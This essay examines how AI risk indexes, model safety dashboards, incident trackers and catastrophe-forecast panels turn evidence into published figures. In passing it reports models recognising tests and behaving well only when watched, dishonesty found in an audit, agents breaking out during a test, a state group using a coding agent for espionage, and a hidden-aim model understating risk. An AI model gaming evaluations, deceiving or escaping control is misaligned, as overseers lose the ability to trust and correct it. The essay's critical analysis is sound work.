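A risk clock is supposed to show how dangerous AI is as a whole, but the best-documented indexes and dashboards measure narrower things. Some grade companies on their safety practices, some score models on their behaviour in tests, and others count reports of harm. Their makers publish much more evidence than IMD does, so we can trace how information about a company, model or event becomes a published figure, and see what that figure leaves out.

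### Grading companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) resembles a school report for AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence about the leading companies twice a year, and outside experts turn it into grades from A+ to F. The fourth edition came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies. Its 37 indicators fall into six domains:

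- Risk assessment (6 indicators): whether the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and whether outsiders check the tests
- Current harms (9): models' scores on safety tests, privacy, watermarks, serious incidents and military use
- Safety frameworks (4): the company's published rules for handling dangerous models
- Existential safety (4): its plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
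- Governance and accountability (4): its legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers
- Information sharing (10): how much it discloses, and its stance on regulation

The panel has seven members, among them Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Reviewers grade only the domains in their own field. They give each company one letter grade per domain and decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. The Future of Life Institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages them across reviewers to score each domain, and averages the six domain scores.

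| Company | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | yes |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | yes |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | yes |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.87 | D- | no |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | no |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | no |
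| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | no |

The earlier scores come from the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which lists Z.ai under its old name, Zhipu AI.

### How Mistral got its F

Mistral, a French company, came last. For risk assessment, the reviewers worked from tables comparing the companies. Anthropic's entry on biological and chemical weapons includes trials in which nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tried to get dangerous help from its model Claude Opus 4.7. Mistral's entries on those weapons and on cyberattacks contain only the words "Not Mentioned". The institute's staff also found no public scheme that pays outsiders for discovering flaws in Mistral's models. Mistral got an F, the grade reserved for companies with "no credible assessment".

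Mistral got an F in four other domains. It has published no safety framework, and it lets anyone download its best models without safeguards against tampering. Its only better grade was a D- for information sharing.

Mistral's overall score of 0.33 is slightly too high for its letter grades. If every reviewer had given it an F in the five failed domains, the score would have been below 0.17, so at least one reviewer must have graded it above an F in at least one of them. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell which domain the reviewers disagreed about or how strongly.

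An empty column can mean that Mistral doesn't test for these dangers or that it tests and doesn't publish the results. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Silence is still a fair reason for a low grade, since a company that wants the public's trust can be expected to disclose its precautions. But the F reflects the precautions Mistral has made visible, and it doesn't show that its models are the most dangerous. Anthropic, which ranked first, built Mythos, a system that found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in virtually every major operating system and browser.

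The letter grades depend on how the institute rounds scores. It appears to round down, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ rather than a B-, which starts at 2.7. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, and the institute gives it a C in the results table but a C+ in the text above. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that one company each from the United States, China and Europe had failed. If the institute had rounded to the nearest grade, xAI and DeepSeek would have got a D-, and only the European company would have failed.

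### Objections to the grades

Because the reviewers set their own weights, they can treat similar conduct differently. They criticised Anthropic's military work, although the company had kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to the institute, Anthropic was the only company for which they explicitly weighed military use, even though xAI had committed to military deployment "without ideological constraints". The reviewers gave Alibaba Cloud a D- on governance, citing retaliation against a whistleblower, but gave an F to DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which had no reported incidents of that kind.

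The institute says it wants experts to emphasise what they consider most critical, and concedes that this makes the grades less consistent. It gives all reviewers the same written scale, which sets fixed standards instead of ranking companies against each other.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) used a stricter method, scoring twelve companies' frameworks criterion by criterion. It found that seven of the twelve scored 0 per cent on the involvement of internal auditors. Readers who think internal audits are unimportant can disregard that result, but not a reviewer's private weighting. This method also relies on what companies write down, though, and according to the same study, vague wording in the frameworks limits what regulators can verify.

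The missing survey replies are a bigger problem. The institute sent each company 35 questions about things it couldn't learn from public sources, and five of the nine answered. Those five took the top five places in the ranking. Careful companies may have more to report and more reason to report it. But answering the survey is also one of the ten indicators of information sharing, and the answers give reviewers favourable evidence they wouldn't otherwise see. Z.ai, which answered, finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, so the reply alone could have decided their order.

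The institute replies that it relies mainly on public evidence and uses the survey to fill gaps. Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because their government expects other things of them, so the institute also gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. It can't check what companies tell it or publish about themselves, though, and has to assume that official reports are true.

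Critics can also point out that the institute campaigns on the subject it grades. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States, according to a list of announcements on its page *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. One indicator in the index covers companies' positions on safety laws. Another records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The statement had 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. A company could reject the statement and still test its models carefully.

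The institute defends the index by saying that outsiders do all the grading and that it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Some of these reviewers are also campaigners, such as Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a youth organisation that advocates AI regulation. The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. Its president, Max Tegmark, said of the first edition that "the purpose of this is not to shame anybody", in an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Both disputed indicators are in the information sharing domain, so a reader who opposes regulation can set that domain aside and still use the other five.

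### Scoring models

The AI Dashboard ranks models instead of companies. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, runs it and described it in late 2025 in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The dashboard has separate leaderboards for text abilities, image abilities and risk. The risk score is the plain average of six tests, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer.

The tests cover very different kinds of misbehaviour:

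- Agent Red Teaming: how easily attackers can get an AI agent to break its rules
- Virology: how far a model helps with hazardous questions that it ought to refuse
- Overconfidence: how far a model's stated confidence differs from its accuracy on 2,500 difficult academic questions
- MASK: how easily pressure makes a model lie
- Machiavelli: how much a model deceives others in text-based games
- TextQuests: how much wanton harm it does in text-based adventure games

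The Future of Life Institute uses the dashboard as one of its nine indicators of current harms. The institute reproduced these scores from 15 May 2026, which included none for Meta's model.

| Model | Average | Agent Red Teaming | Virology | Over-confidence | MASK | Machiavelli | TextQuests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8 | 44.5 | 42.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 56.0 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.3 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 41.9 | 9.9 | 52.0 | 24.4 |
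| Grok 4.3 | 47.1 | 90.1 | 43.9 | 42.5 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 3.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 54.5 | 75.8 | 98.4 | 58.5 | 15.8 | 56.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 56.3 | missing | 99.5 | 66.3 | 38.5 | 60.1 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 68.0 | 99.5 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 55.7 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.2 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 57.1 | 32.6 | 54.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large | 69.3 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 58.6 | 66.1 | 19.5 |

Claude Opus 4.7's overconfidence score of 28.1 comes from thousands of answers, each with a statement of how sure the model was. Roughly speaking, a model that claims to be 90 per cent sure and is right 62 per cent of the time would score 28. The dashboard averages that score with five others to get 34.8, which put Opus 4.7 first. That result then became a small part of the evidence for Anthropic's B- on current harms.

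The average gives a point of overconfidence on an exam the same weight as a point of help with dangerous viruses. GPT-5.5 ranks above Grok 4.3 because it resists attackers much better and rarely lies under pressure, but its virology score is almost twice as bad. A health ministry worried about engineered pandemics and a bank worried about attacks on its AI agents should therefore rank these two models in opposite orders.

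### What the test scores leave out

Different tests can also rank different models first. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers results from three other collections of safety tests. Alibaba's Qwen came first on HELM Safety, a Stanford collection that covers risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. Z.ai's GLM came first on AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, which checks whether models refuse requests that break laws or company policies. Claude Opus 4.7 came first on TrustLLM, which includes truthfulness and privacy. All four collections put Mistral last, so the choice of tests affected first place more than last place.

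The argument for the dashboard's six tests is that their results have little correlation with general ability. On many other safety tests, a model scores better just because it is more capable, so its developer can present a gain in ability as a gain in safety, which researchers call "safetywashing".

A model that recognises a test may behave well only while it thinks someone is checking. When the Center for AI Safety launched the dashboard, it ranked Claude Opus 4.5 safest, with a score of 33.6. In the same newsletter, it reported that Anthropic's own audit had found a tendency towards "evaluation awareness" and dishonesty in that model. The center deserves credit for reporting this alongside the ranking, but a plain average of test results doesn't adjust for it. If one model recognises the tests and another doesn't, the first may score better even if both behave the same way in ordinary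 use.

The scores also don't account for how a model is deployed. A million users can do more harm with a fairly safe model than ten users can with an unsafe one, and the company's monitoring may catch misuse that the model itself allows. None of the six tests measures how well a model can carry out a cyberattack, which was the danger in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

### Counting reports of harm

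Incident trackers cover past events, so they avoid the artificial conditions of a test. The AI Incident Database collects reports from the public and experts, which its editors review. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker that uses a language model to classify 1,600 of these incidents.

People had classified only a fraction of the database by hand. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted 214 incidents with labels from a taxonomy of harms designed at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The MIT tracker adapts the same taxonomy so that software can apply it to every entry.

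An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 illustrates the choices involved. According to Anthropic, a group backed by the Chinese state used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty targets and broke into a few of them. For a case like this to count, somebody has to submit a report. An editor then decides whether it describes an incident or a more general issue, and whether the database already contains it. Editors at the AI Incident Database are supposed to consult more detailed rules when the attribution is contested. It was contested here, because critics complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to verify its account.

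The language model then processes the reports and would presumably label this campaign as intentional and occurring after the product's release. It also rates the severity of each type of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. In the published totals, the campaign would add one incident to the 1,600 and raise the share of intentional incidents, currently 51 per cent, by about 0.03 percentage points. A single fake video of a politician would change both figures by the same amount.

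The video example is realistic, since systems that generate video, voices or images account for about half of all reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline*. Fake videos are easy for the public to notice and for journalists to write about, but a company that uses a biased program to reject job applicants may harm more people without any of them finding out.

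The MIT team also found that the proportion of incidents caused by AI's lack of ability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. AI may have become more reliable, but the proportion would also fall if the number of such failures stayed constant while fakes multiplied. For example, 50 failures make up 50 per cent of 100 incidents but 25 per cent of 200.

Only 2 per cent of the incidents happened before a system's release, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in uncontrolled AI, because a model may well first try to escape control inside the company testing it. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, and the public learned of it only because OpenAI disclosed it.

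The team acknowledges that the tracker's sample is biased because reporting is voluntary, and that the quality of the reports varies. They have corrected the software after spot checks but haven't completed a systematic study of its accuracy. They advise readers to treat trends as indicative. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes the tool as a proof of concept.

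The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor takes news events about AI from a service called Event Registry. Language models then sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated events. The monitor therefore depends on newspapers, as IMD's clock does, rather than on volunteers to submit reports. The OECD adopted this method in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older events, so comparisons across that date are unreliable until it finishes.

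Some harms don't fit into either system because they develop gradually rather than as events with a date. For example, students may learn less because AI writes their essays, or a few companies may slowly become too powerful to regulate. The Future of Life Institute says its own index probably understates some harms for the same reason, including harms to education and the concentration of power.

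### When indicators properly disagree

Of the seven companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in both summer 2025 and summer 2026, six scored higher in 2026 and only xAI scored lower. Taken at face value, this is good news, but AI also became much more capable over the same period. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 could complete 16.1 per cent of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard, about twice as many as the next-best model. More capable AI can do more damage if something goes wrong.

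A measure of a company's precautions can improve while a measure of the risk worsens, and both can be right. Suppose better precautions cut the chance that a dangerous model gets past the company's checks from 10 to 5 per cent, while the damage such a model could do quadruples. The company deserves a better grade for its precautions, even though the expected damage has doubled.

The higher grades are weaker evidence of improvement than they seem, however. Anthropic's score rose by only 0.02, which a new reviewer or two new indicators could easily cause. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all scored higher than a year earlier, although the reviewers found that they had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition to a B- in the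 next, even though one reviewer thought the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers may have decided that a more detailed framework made up for a weaker promise, but a reader who considers the promise more important would have lowered the grade.

A single act can make a company look better on one indicator and worse on another. When Anthropic published its report on the espionage campaign, it gave reviewers evidence of openness about incidents, which raises scores in the company index, but it also added a case to the incident trackers.

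The indicators could also all improve or stay the same while AI became more dangerous. A company might train a far more powerful model and publish an excellent safety report. The model might recognise the tests and behave perfectly in them, and nobody might report any harm in its first months. The company's grade would then go up, the model's risk score would go down, and the incident count wouldn't change. The danger from a model that hides its intentions would have grown, but none of the three figures would reflect it.

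### What separate figures preserve

A dashboard lets readers see disagreements between scores that an average would conceal, though it doesn't solve these problems. When the Center for AI Safety launched its dashboard, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on both leaderboards for ability and ninth for risk. Averaging those ranks would have put it in the upper middle, next to models that were mediocre at everything. Someone choosing a model for a harmless task would care about its ability, but someone worried about misuse would want to know that the most capable model at the time was also one of the less safe ones.

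The domain grades in the company index also show differences that the overall grade hides. Anthropic's C+, which alone indicates only slightly above-average performance, combines a B+ for information sharing with a D+ for existential safety. That D+ was the highest grade any company got for its plans to control very advanced AI, and reviewers found that even the three leading companies had "no explicit safety strategy".

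Separate figures also show where data is missing. Qwen has no result for Agent Red Teaming, so its average of 56.3 covers only five tests. The other models' results on that test range from 41.5 to 90.9. The best of those results would have moved Qwen from fifth to fourth among the eight models, and the worst would have dropped it to seventh.

Component scores also make mistakes easier to find. In the HELM Safety results that the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a zero on a multiple-choice test of social bias and a reported average of 0.87 over five tests. That average leaves out the zero; including it would give 0.70. There may have been a good reason to exclude it, since random guessing would score above zero and the scoring program may have been unable to read the model's answers. On AIR-Bench, the same model has a reported average of 0.77, but no average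 of its four component scores could be that low, because they range from 0.81 to 0.85. Nobody outside the institute could have noticed these discrepancies without the component scores, though we can't tell whether either figure affected Google DeepMind's C for current harms.

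## Do dashboards that give probabilities say more than a clock?

Dashboards that give probabilities are more informative than a clock because each probability refers to a particular event with a deadline, so readers can compare it with other forecasts of the same event. The probability may still be inaccurate. One panel of experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3 per cent, while another put the chance of catastrophic harm from a single kind of AI risk at 21.5 per cent. Much of that gap arises because the panels defined catastrophe differently.

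### How AIRO makes a forecast

The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) is the Forecasting Research Institute's weekly dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made by AI models. The institute uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of what AI models can do, with at most one from each model family. At the launch on 11 September 2026, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

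According to the Forecasting Research Institute, each model submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The dashboard's headline figure is the unweighted median of the four forecasts, or the average of the middle two.

The main questions concern a catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people. The models estimate the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause, and the chance of one with AI as the proximate cause, over periods from six months to the rest of the century. They also forecast whether AI will help to disempower humanity, and how much harm will come from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI. The questions about these incidents have lower thresholds, such as 100,000 deaths or 220 billion dollars of damage, so an incident that kills nobody can count.

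The Forecasting Research Institute published the first forecasts next to those of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of human experts who had answered similar questions in May and June.

| Deadline | AI catastrophe: AIRO | AI catastrophe: LEAP experts | Any catastrophe: AIRO | Any catastrophe: LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | not given | 0.04% | not given |
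| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | not given |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

Readers can do arithmetic with these figures that they can't do with a clock. AIRO's chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.01 per cent for the first year, then averages about 0.14 per cent a year until the end of 2030, 0.28 per cent a year from 2031 to 2050, and 0.13 per cent a year after that. In the models' forecasts, the annual risk grows about fourteenfold after next autumn and roughly halves after 2050. The fall may reflect an assumption that people will either have lost control of very powerful AI by then or have learned to manage it. Sceptics can look for the reason in the explanations and argue with it.

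The headline figures hide some disagreement. For 2050, the four forecasts ranged from 1.5 per cent (Opus 5) to 7.5 per cent (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6 per cent. The middle two forecasts average 6 per cent and neither can be above 7.5, so neither can be below 4.5. Three models were therefore fairly close together, while Opus 5's forecast was at most a third of any other. The median does not reflect the size of that gap. If Opus 5 had answered zero, the median would still have been 6 per cent, but the mean would have fallen from 5.25 to about 4.9.

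AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on progress in AI. The models forecast the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead, with a median of 176 for 10 March 2027. Each model then assumed that the score would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast, a level with a one-in-four chance of being exceeded according to that forecast. On that assumption, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47 per cent to about 0.67 per cent.

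IMD's list of signals for the clock's next move has a similar purpose, but IMD didn't say how far each signal would move the clock. AIRO's factor, though, doesn't isolate the effect of more capable AI. A surprisingly high score in March might also mean that companies were racing each other harder and testing less, which could have affected the models' estimates.

### How good are AI models at forecasting?

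On questions that resolve within weeks or months, the best AI systems are probably about as accurate as superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. The evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing competition that the institute also runs. It is designed to take half its questions from software that generates them from data series, such as share prices and conflict statistics, and half from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chances of events.

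In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, which means that equally good forecasters would often differ by at least as much. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with parity but don't rule out a modest gap. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since.

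Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the people in the 2024 comparison worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters depend on discussion and updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison's result, but the objection is reasonable. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that AI would need about six more months to match the very best human forecasters.

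A more important objection for AIRO is that much of the systems' accuracy may come from other people's forecasts. On the market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August and, after correcting for the number of tests, found that none had beaten the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so the humans had no clear advantage over the market either.

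Matching a good market price is useful when there is one, but there is no comparable price for an AI catastrophe by 2050, since a trader who bet on it would wait decades to be paid. The models would have to rely on published opinions and their own reasoning, and ForecastBench is little evidence of how well they do that. There are no data on past AI catastrophes, and in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters observed that AI does well on weather, sport and finance but struggles where data are sparse.

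Small probabilities are also hard to check. If a forecaster gives 0.5 per cent to each of 1,000 unrelated events, about five should happen. If only one does, the forecaster was probably too pessimistic, but a test with 20 such events would very likely produce none whether or not the forecaster was too pessimistic. A model could be very accurate when it gives probabilities of 40 or 60 per cent and still be wrong by a factor of ten when it gives very small ones.

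Matching superforecasters might not be a high standard on this subject. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. A system that has learned to forecast like superforecasters may be too confident of slow progress as well, although AIRO's models at least read recent news before they answer.

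### Four models may be little better than one

AI models learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes, so averaging their forecasts may not help much. If each forecast has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average of n forecasts is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Averaging four independent forecasts halves the error. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8 (an invented figure), the error falls by only 8 per cent, and even 241 models would reduce it by 11 per cent. AIRO takes a median, so these figures don't apply exactly, but a median can't remove a mistake that all the models share.

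In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The question didn't specify a time frame, and the models couldn't search the web. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

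Of the models' explanations, 18 per cent referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how companies train their models. The agreement would then come from a common source, and it doesn't show that the models have information researchers lack. Newer models agreed even more closely, which would make an ensemble of the newest models less diverse than it looks.

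AIRO's models do their own research, so their errors may be less alike, and Opus 5's low forecast shows that they don't always agree. But web search gives them another source in common, since all four can find the same expert surveys. They could also find AIRO's earlier forecasts, unless the institute prevents it. If a model treated last week's figure as evidence for this week's, the dashboard would look more stable than the models' knowledge justifies.

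The institute says AIRO lets it track changes in the likelihood of catastrophe in close to real time. But the figure will sometimes change for other reasons. Suppose the middle two forecasts for 2050 were 5 and 7 per cent, and a new model with a forecast of 7 per cent replaced Opus 5. The headline figure would rise from 6 to 7 per cent even if nothing had happened in the world. In Kauk's study, more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher probabilities, so replacing old models with better ones might push the figure up repeatedly. The institute could deal with this by running the old and new ensembles side by side for a few weeks.

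Forecasts from models can also vary by chance. Kauk asked every model the same question five times and found that only a little over half of the variation among single answers reflected lasting differences between the models and their settings. The rest was noise between runs. If AIRO's forecasts are similarly noisy, a small change from one week to the next means very little.

It is also odd to ask AI systems how dangerous AI is. A company could train its models to play down the danger, or a model could exaggerate it after being trained on a lot of science fiction. There is no sign of simple self-interest in the launch forecasts, since the highest figure came from OpenAI's newest model in the ensemble. More troubling, a model with hidden aims would have a reason to give a low figure, so we could trust the forecast least in the situation it was supposed to warn us about. That is a good argument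 for keeping human panels such as LEAP alongside AIRO, which the institute describes as a supplement to asking people.

### Two human panels, 0.3 per cent and 21.5 per cent

LEAP is a three-year project that surveys computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025; Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*). Its ninth wave covered AI catastrophes.

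The other panel took part in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasoning in between. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The highest figure, 21.5 per cent, was for "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems that acquire abilities such as deception, weapons design or hacking and cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident.

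| | LEAP, wave 9 | MIT Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 19 May to 10 June 2026 | September to November 2025, in three rounds |
| What counts | AI directly causes a catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | More than 1 million deaths, or 100 billion dollars of losses, or an equivalent harm to society, from a given risk |
| Deadlines | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | September 2030 |
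| Policy | Forecasters judge what governments will do | No additional measures against AI risks |
| Published figure | Median | Mean |
| Chance by 2030 | 0.3% | 21.5% for dangerous capabilities |

The MIT figure is about 70 times the LEAP figure. Much of the difference comes from the catastrophe thresholds, and almost none from the deadlines, which are only months apart. LEAP's threshold requires about 800 times as many deaths as the MIT study's, which can also be met without any deaths.

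MIT FutureTech, the MIT group behind the study, has published the full scale. It covers ten kinds of harm, including damage to democracy, civil rights and privacy, and the experts had to use the highest level reached by any kind of harm. A "global loss of privacy" therefore counts as catastrophic even if nobody is hurt. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and that experts may have imagined different routes to the same threshold.

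LEAP also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage, so we can estimate the effect of the threshold using the same panel. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave this event a 62 per cent chance by 2050 and, assuming it happens, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying these gives roughly a 15 per cent chance by 2031, though multiplying two medians needn't give the median of the experts' combined answers. Lowering the threshold raises the panel's estimate about fiftyfold, from 0.3 to roughly 15 per cent.

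LEAP's event differs from the MIT study's. The financial thresholds are the same, but LEAP's event is made likelier by a threshold of 50 deaths instead of a million, and by covering every AI danger, while the MIT figure covers only one. It is made less likely by leaving out the collapse of democracy or privacy. We therefore can't say precisely how LEAP's experts would have answered the MIT question, but their figure would probably have been far higher than 0.3 per cent.

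Three other differences push the MIT figure up. One is that the MIT team reports means, which a few very high answers can raise a lot. The AI researchers' answers in Kauk's comparison had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. If the MIT answers were equally lopsided, their median would be about 7 per cent.

The MIT experts also had to assume that nobody would take additional measures against AI risks. When they instead assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, their figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12 per cent. LEAP's forecasters could include such measures in their answers, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

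The MIT experts rated only the risks they specialised in, and some had volunteered for the study. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Specialists may worry more about their own subject than other experts do. Saeri and colleagues add that their panel consists of risk specialists without a record of accurate forecasting, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. In LEAP, though, superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70 per cent chance by 2050, while experts gave it 62 per cent.

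Together these differences could explain the whole gap, and the two panels may hardly disagree about what AI will do. Their figures suggest a sharp disagreement only when read without the definitions.

Some journalists left out the definitions, although University of Queensland (2026) had listed deaths, financial losses and the collapse of democracy as alternative forms of catastrophic harm when it announced the results. A month later, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave a one in five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do enough harm to kill millions. The experts had given that probability for catastrophic harm, which could be purely financial, and not for AI gaining the capabilities. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) turned the probability into a share of scientists,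 with a headline that one in five think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. If every expert had answered 20 per cent, all of them, not just one in five, would have thought it possible.

### What a life is worth in a threshold

A threshold that can be met by either deaths or financial losses sets an exchange rate between them. The MIT study equates a million deaths with 100 billion dollars, or 100,000 dollars per death. AIRO's example of 100,000 deaths or 220 billion dollars works out at 2.2 million dollars per death, and LEAP's 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars works out at 2 billion. The makers probably didn't intend these rates as valuations, but the rates affect what the forecasts are mostly about. At the MIT rate, a financial loss is a comparatively easy way to reach the catastrophic level, while a single crash of an AI-controlled passenger plane might be enough for LEAP's smaller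 event.

Financial losses are also hard to attribute. Technology shares fell after DeepSeek's success, and a commenter on the forum post *Probability of AI-caused disaster* estimated the loss at about a trillion dollars and asked whether it would count as an AI disaster. Some of the post's forecasting questions didn't exclude it, although they were surely meant to cover something else.

Ordinary crime could cause similar confusion. The MIT team first set the catastrophic level at 10 billion dollars, then raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. But its question doesn't specify whether to add up losses over five years. The FBI recorded nearly 21 billion dollars of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, so five years at a similar rate would come to about 100 billion. An expert who added up the losses and blamed AI for a large share could expect a "catastrophe"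 even if little changed from the present. Another expert might have pictured a single enormous attack, and both answers would go into the same average.

### Is a speculative number better than none?

IMD dismisses most public predictions of AI catastrophe as speculative opinion, with some justification. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is "no scientific way to determine the odds" of AI killing off humanity. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, but no comparable record exists for very powerful AI. AI researchers' answers to one question range from 0 to 70 per cent, so many of them must be badly wrong.

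IMD quotes Dario Amodei as giving a 10 to 15 per cent chance of civilisational catastrophe, while the Forecasting Research Institute quotes him at 25 per cent for human extinction within a few decades. Extinction is one kind of civilisational catastrophe, so it can't be more likely. He may have changed his mind, or somebody may have described the event loosely. We noticed the conflict only because these figures are probabilities. If he had set a clock at 20 minutes to midnight in one interview and 15 in another, nobody could have told whether he had contradicted himself.

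Scoring forecasts afterwards reveals little about the headline catastrophes, although defenders of probabilities cite it as an advantage of forecasting defined events. Suppose a reader in 2026 thinks LEAP's 2 per cent by 2050 and AIRO's 6 per cent are equally credible. If 2050 arrives without an AI catastrophe, LEAP gave that outcome a probability of 98 per cent and AIRO 94 per cent, so the reader should now favour LEAP by 51 to 49, which is almost no information after 24 years. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, favouring AIRO by three to one.

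Scoring works much better for smaller events. LEAP's experts gave AI a 62 per cent chance of causing at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050, and the public gave it 35 per cent. A reader who starts with equal confidence in both groups should favour the experts by 64 to 36 if AI causes that much harm by then, and the public by 63 to 37 if it doesn't. Other forecasts can be tested sooner. The median LEAP expert expects the FBI to report cybercrime losses of 25 billion dollars for 2026 if AI progress is slow and 31 billion if it is rapid, so a total of 60 billion would count against both forecasts.

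Good scores on cybercrime forecasts wouldn't prove that the same forecasters are right about extinction, for the same reason that good scores on ForecastBench don't. But bad scores would be a reason to trust them less, and IMD's clock can't be tested this way.

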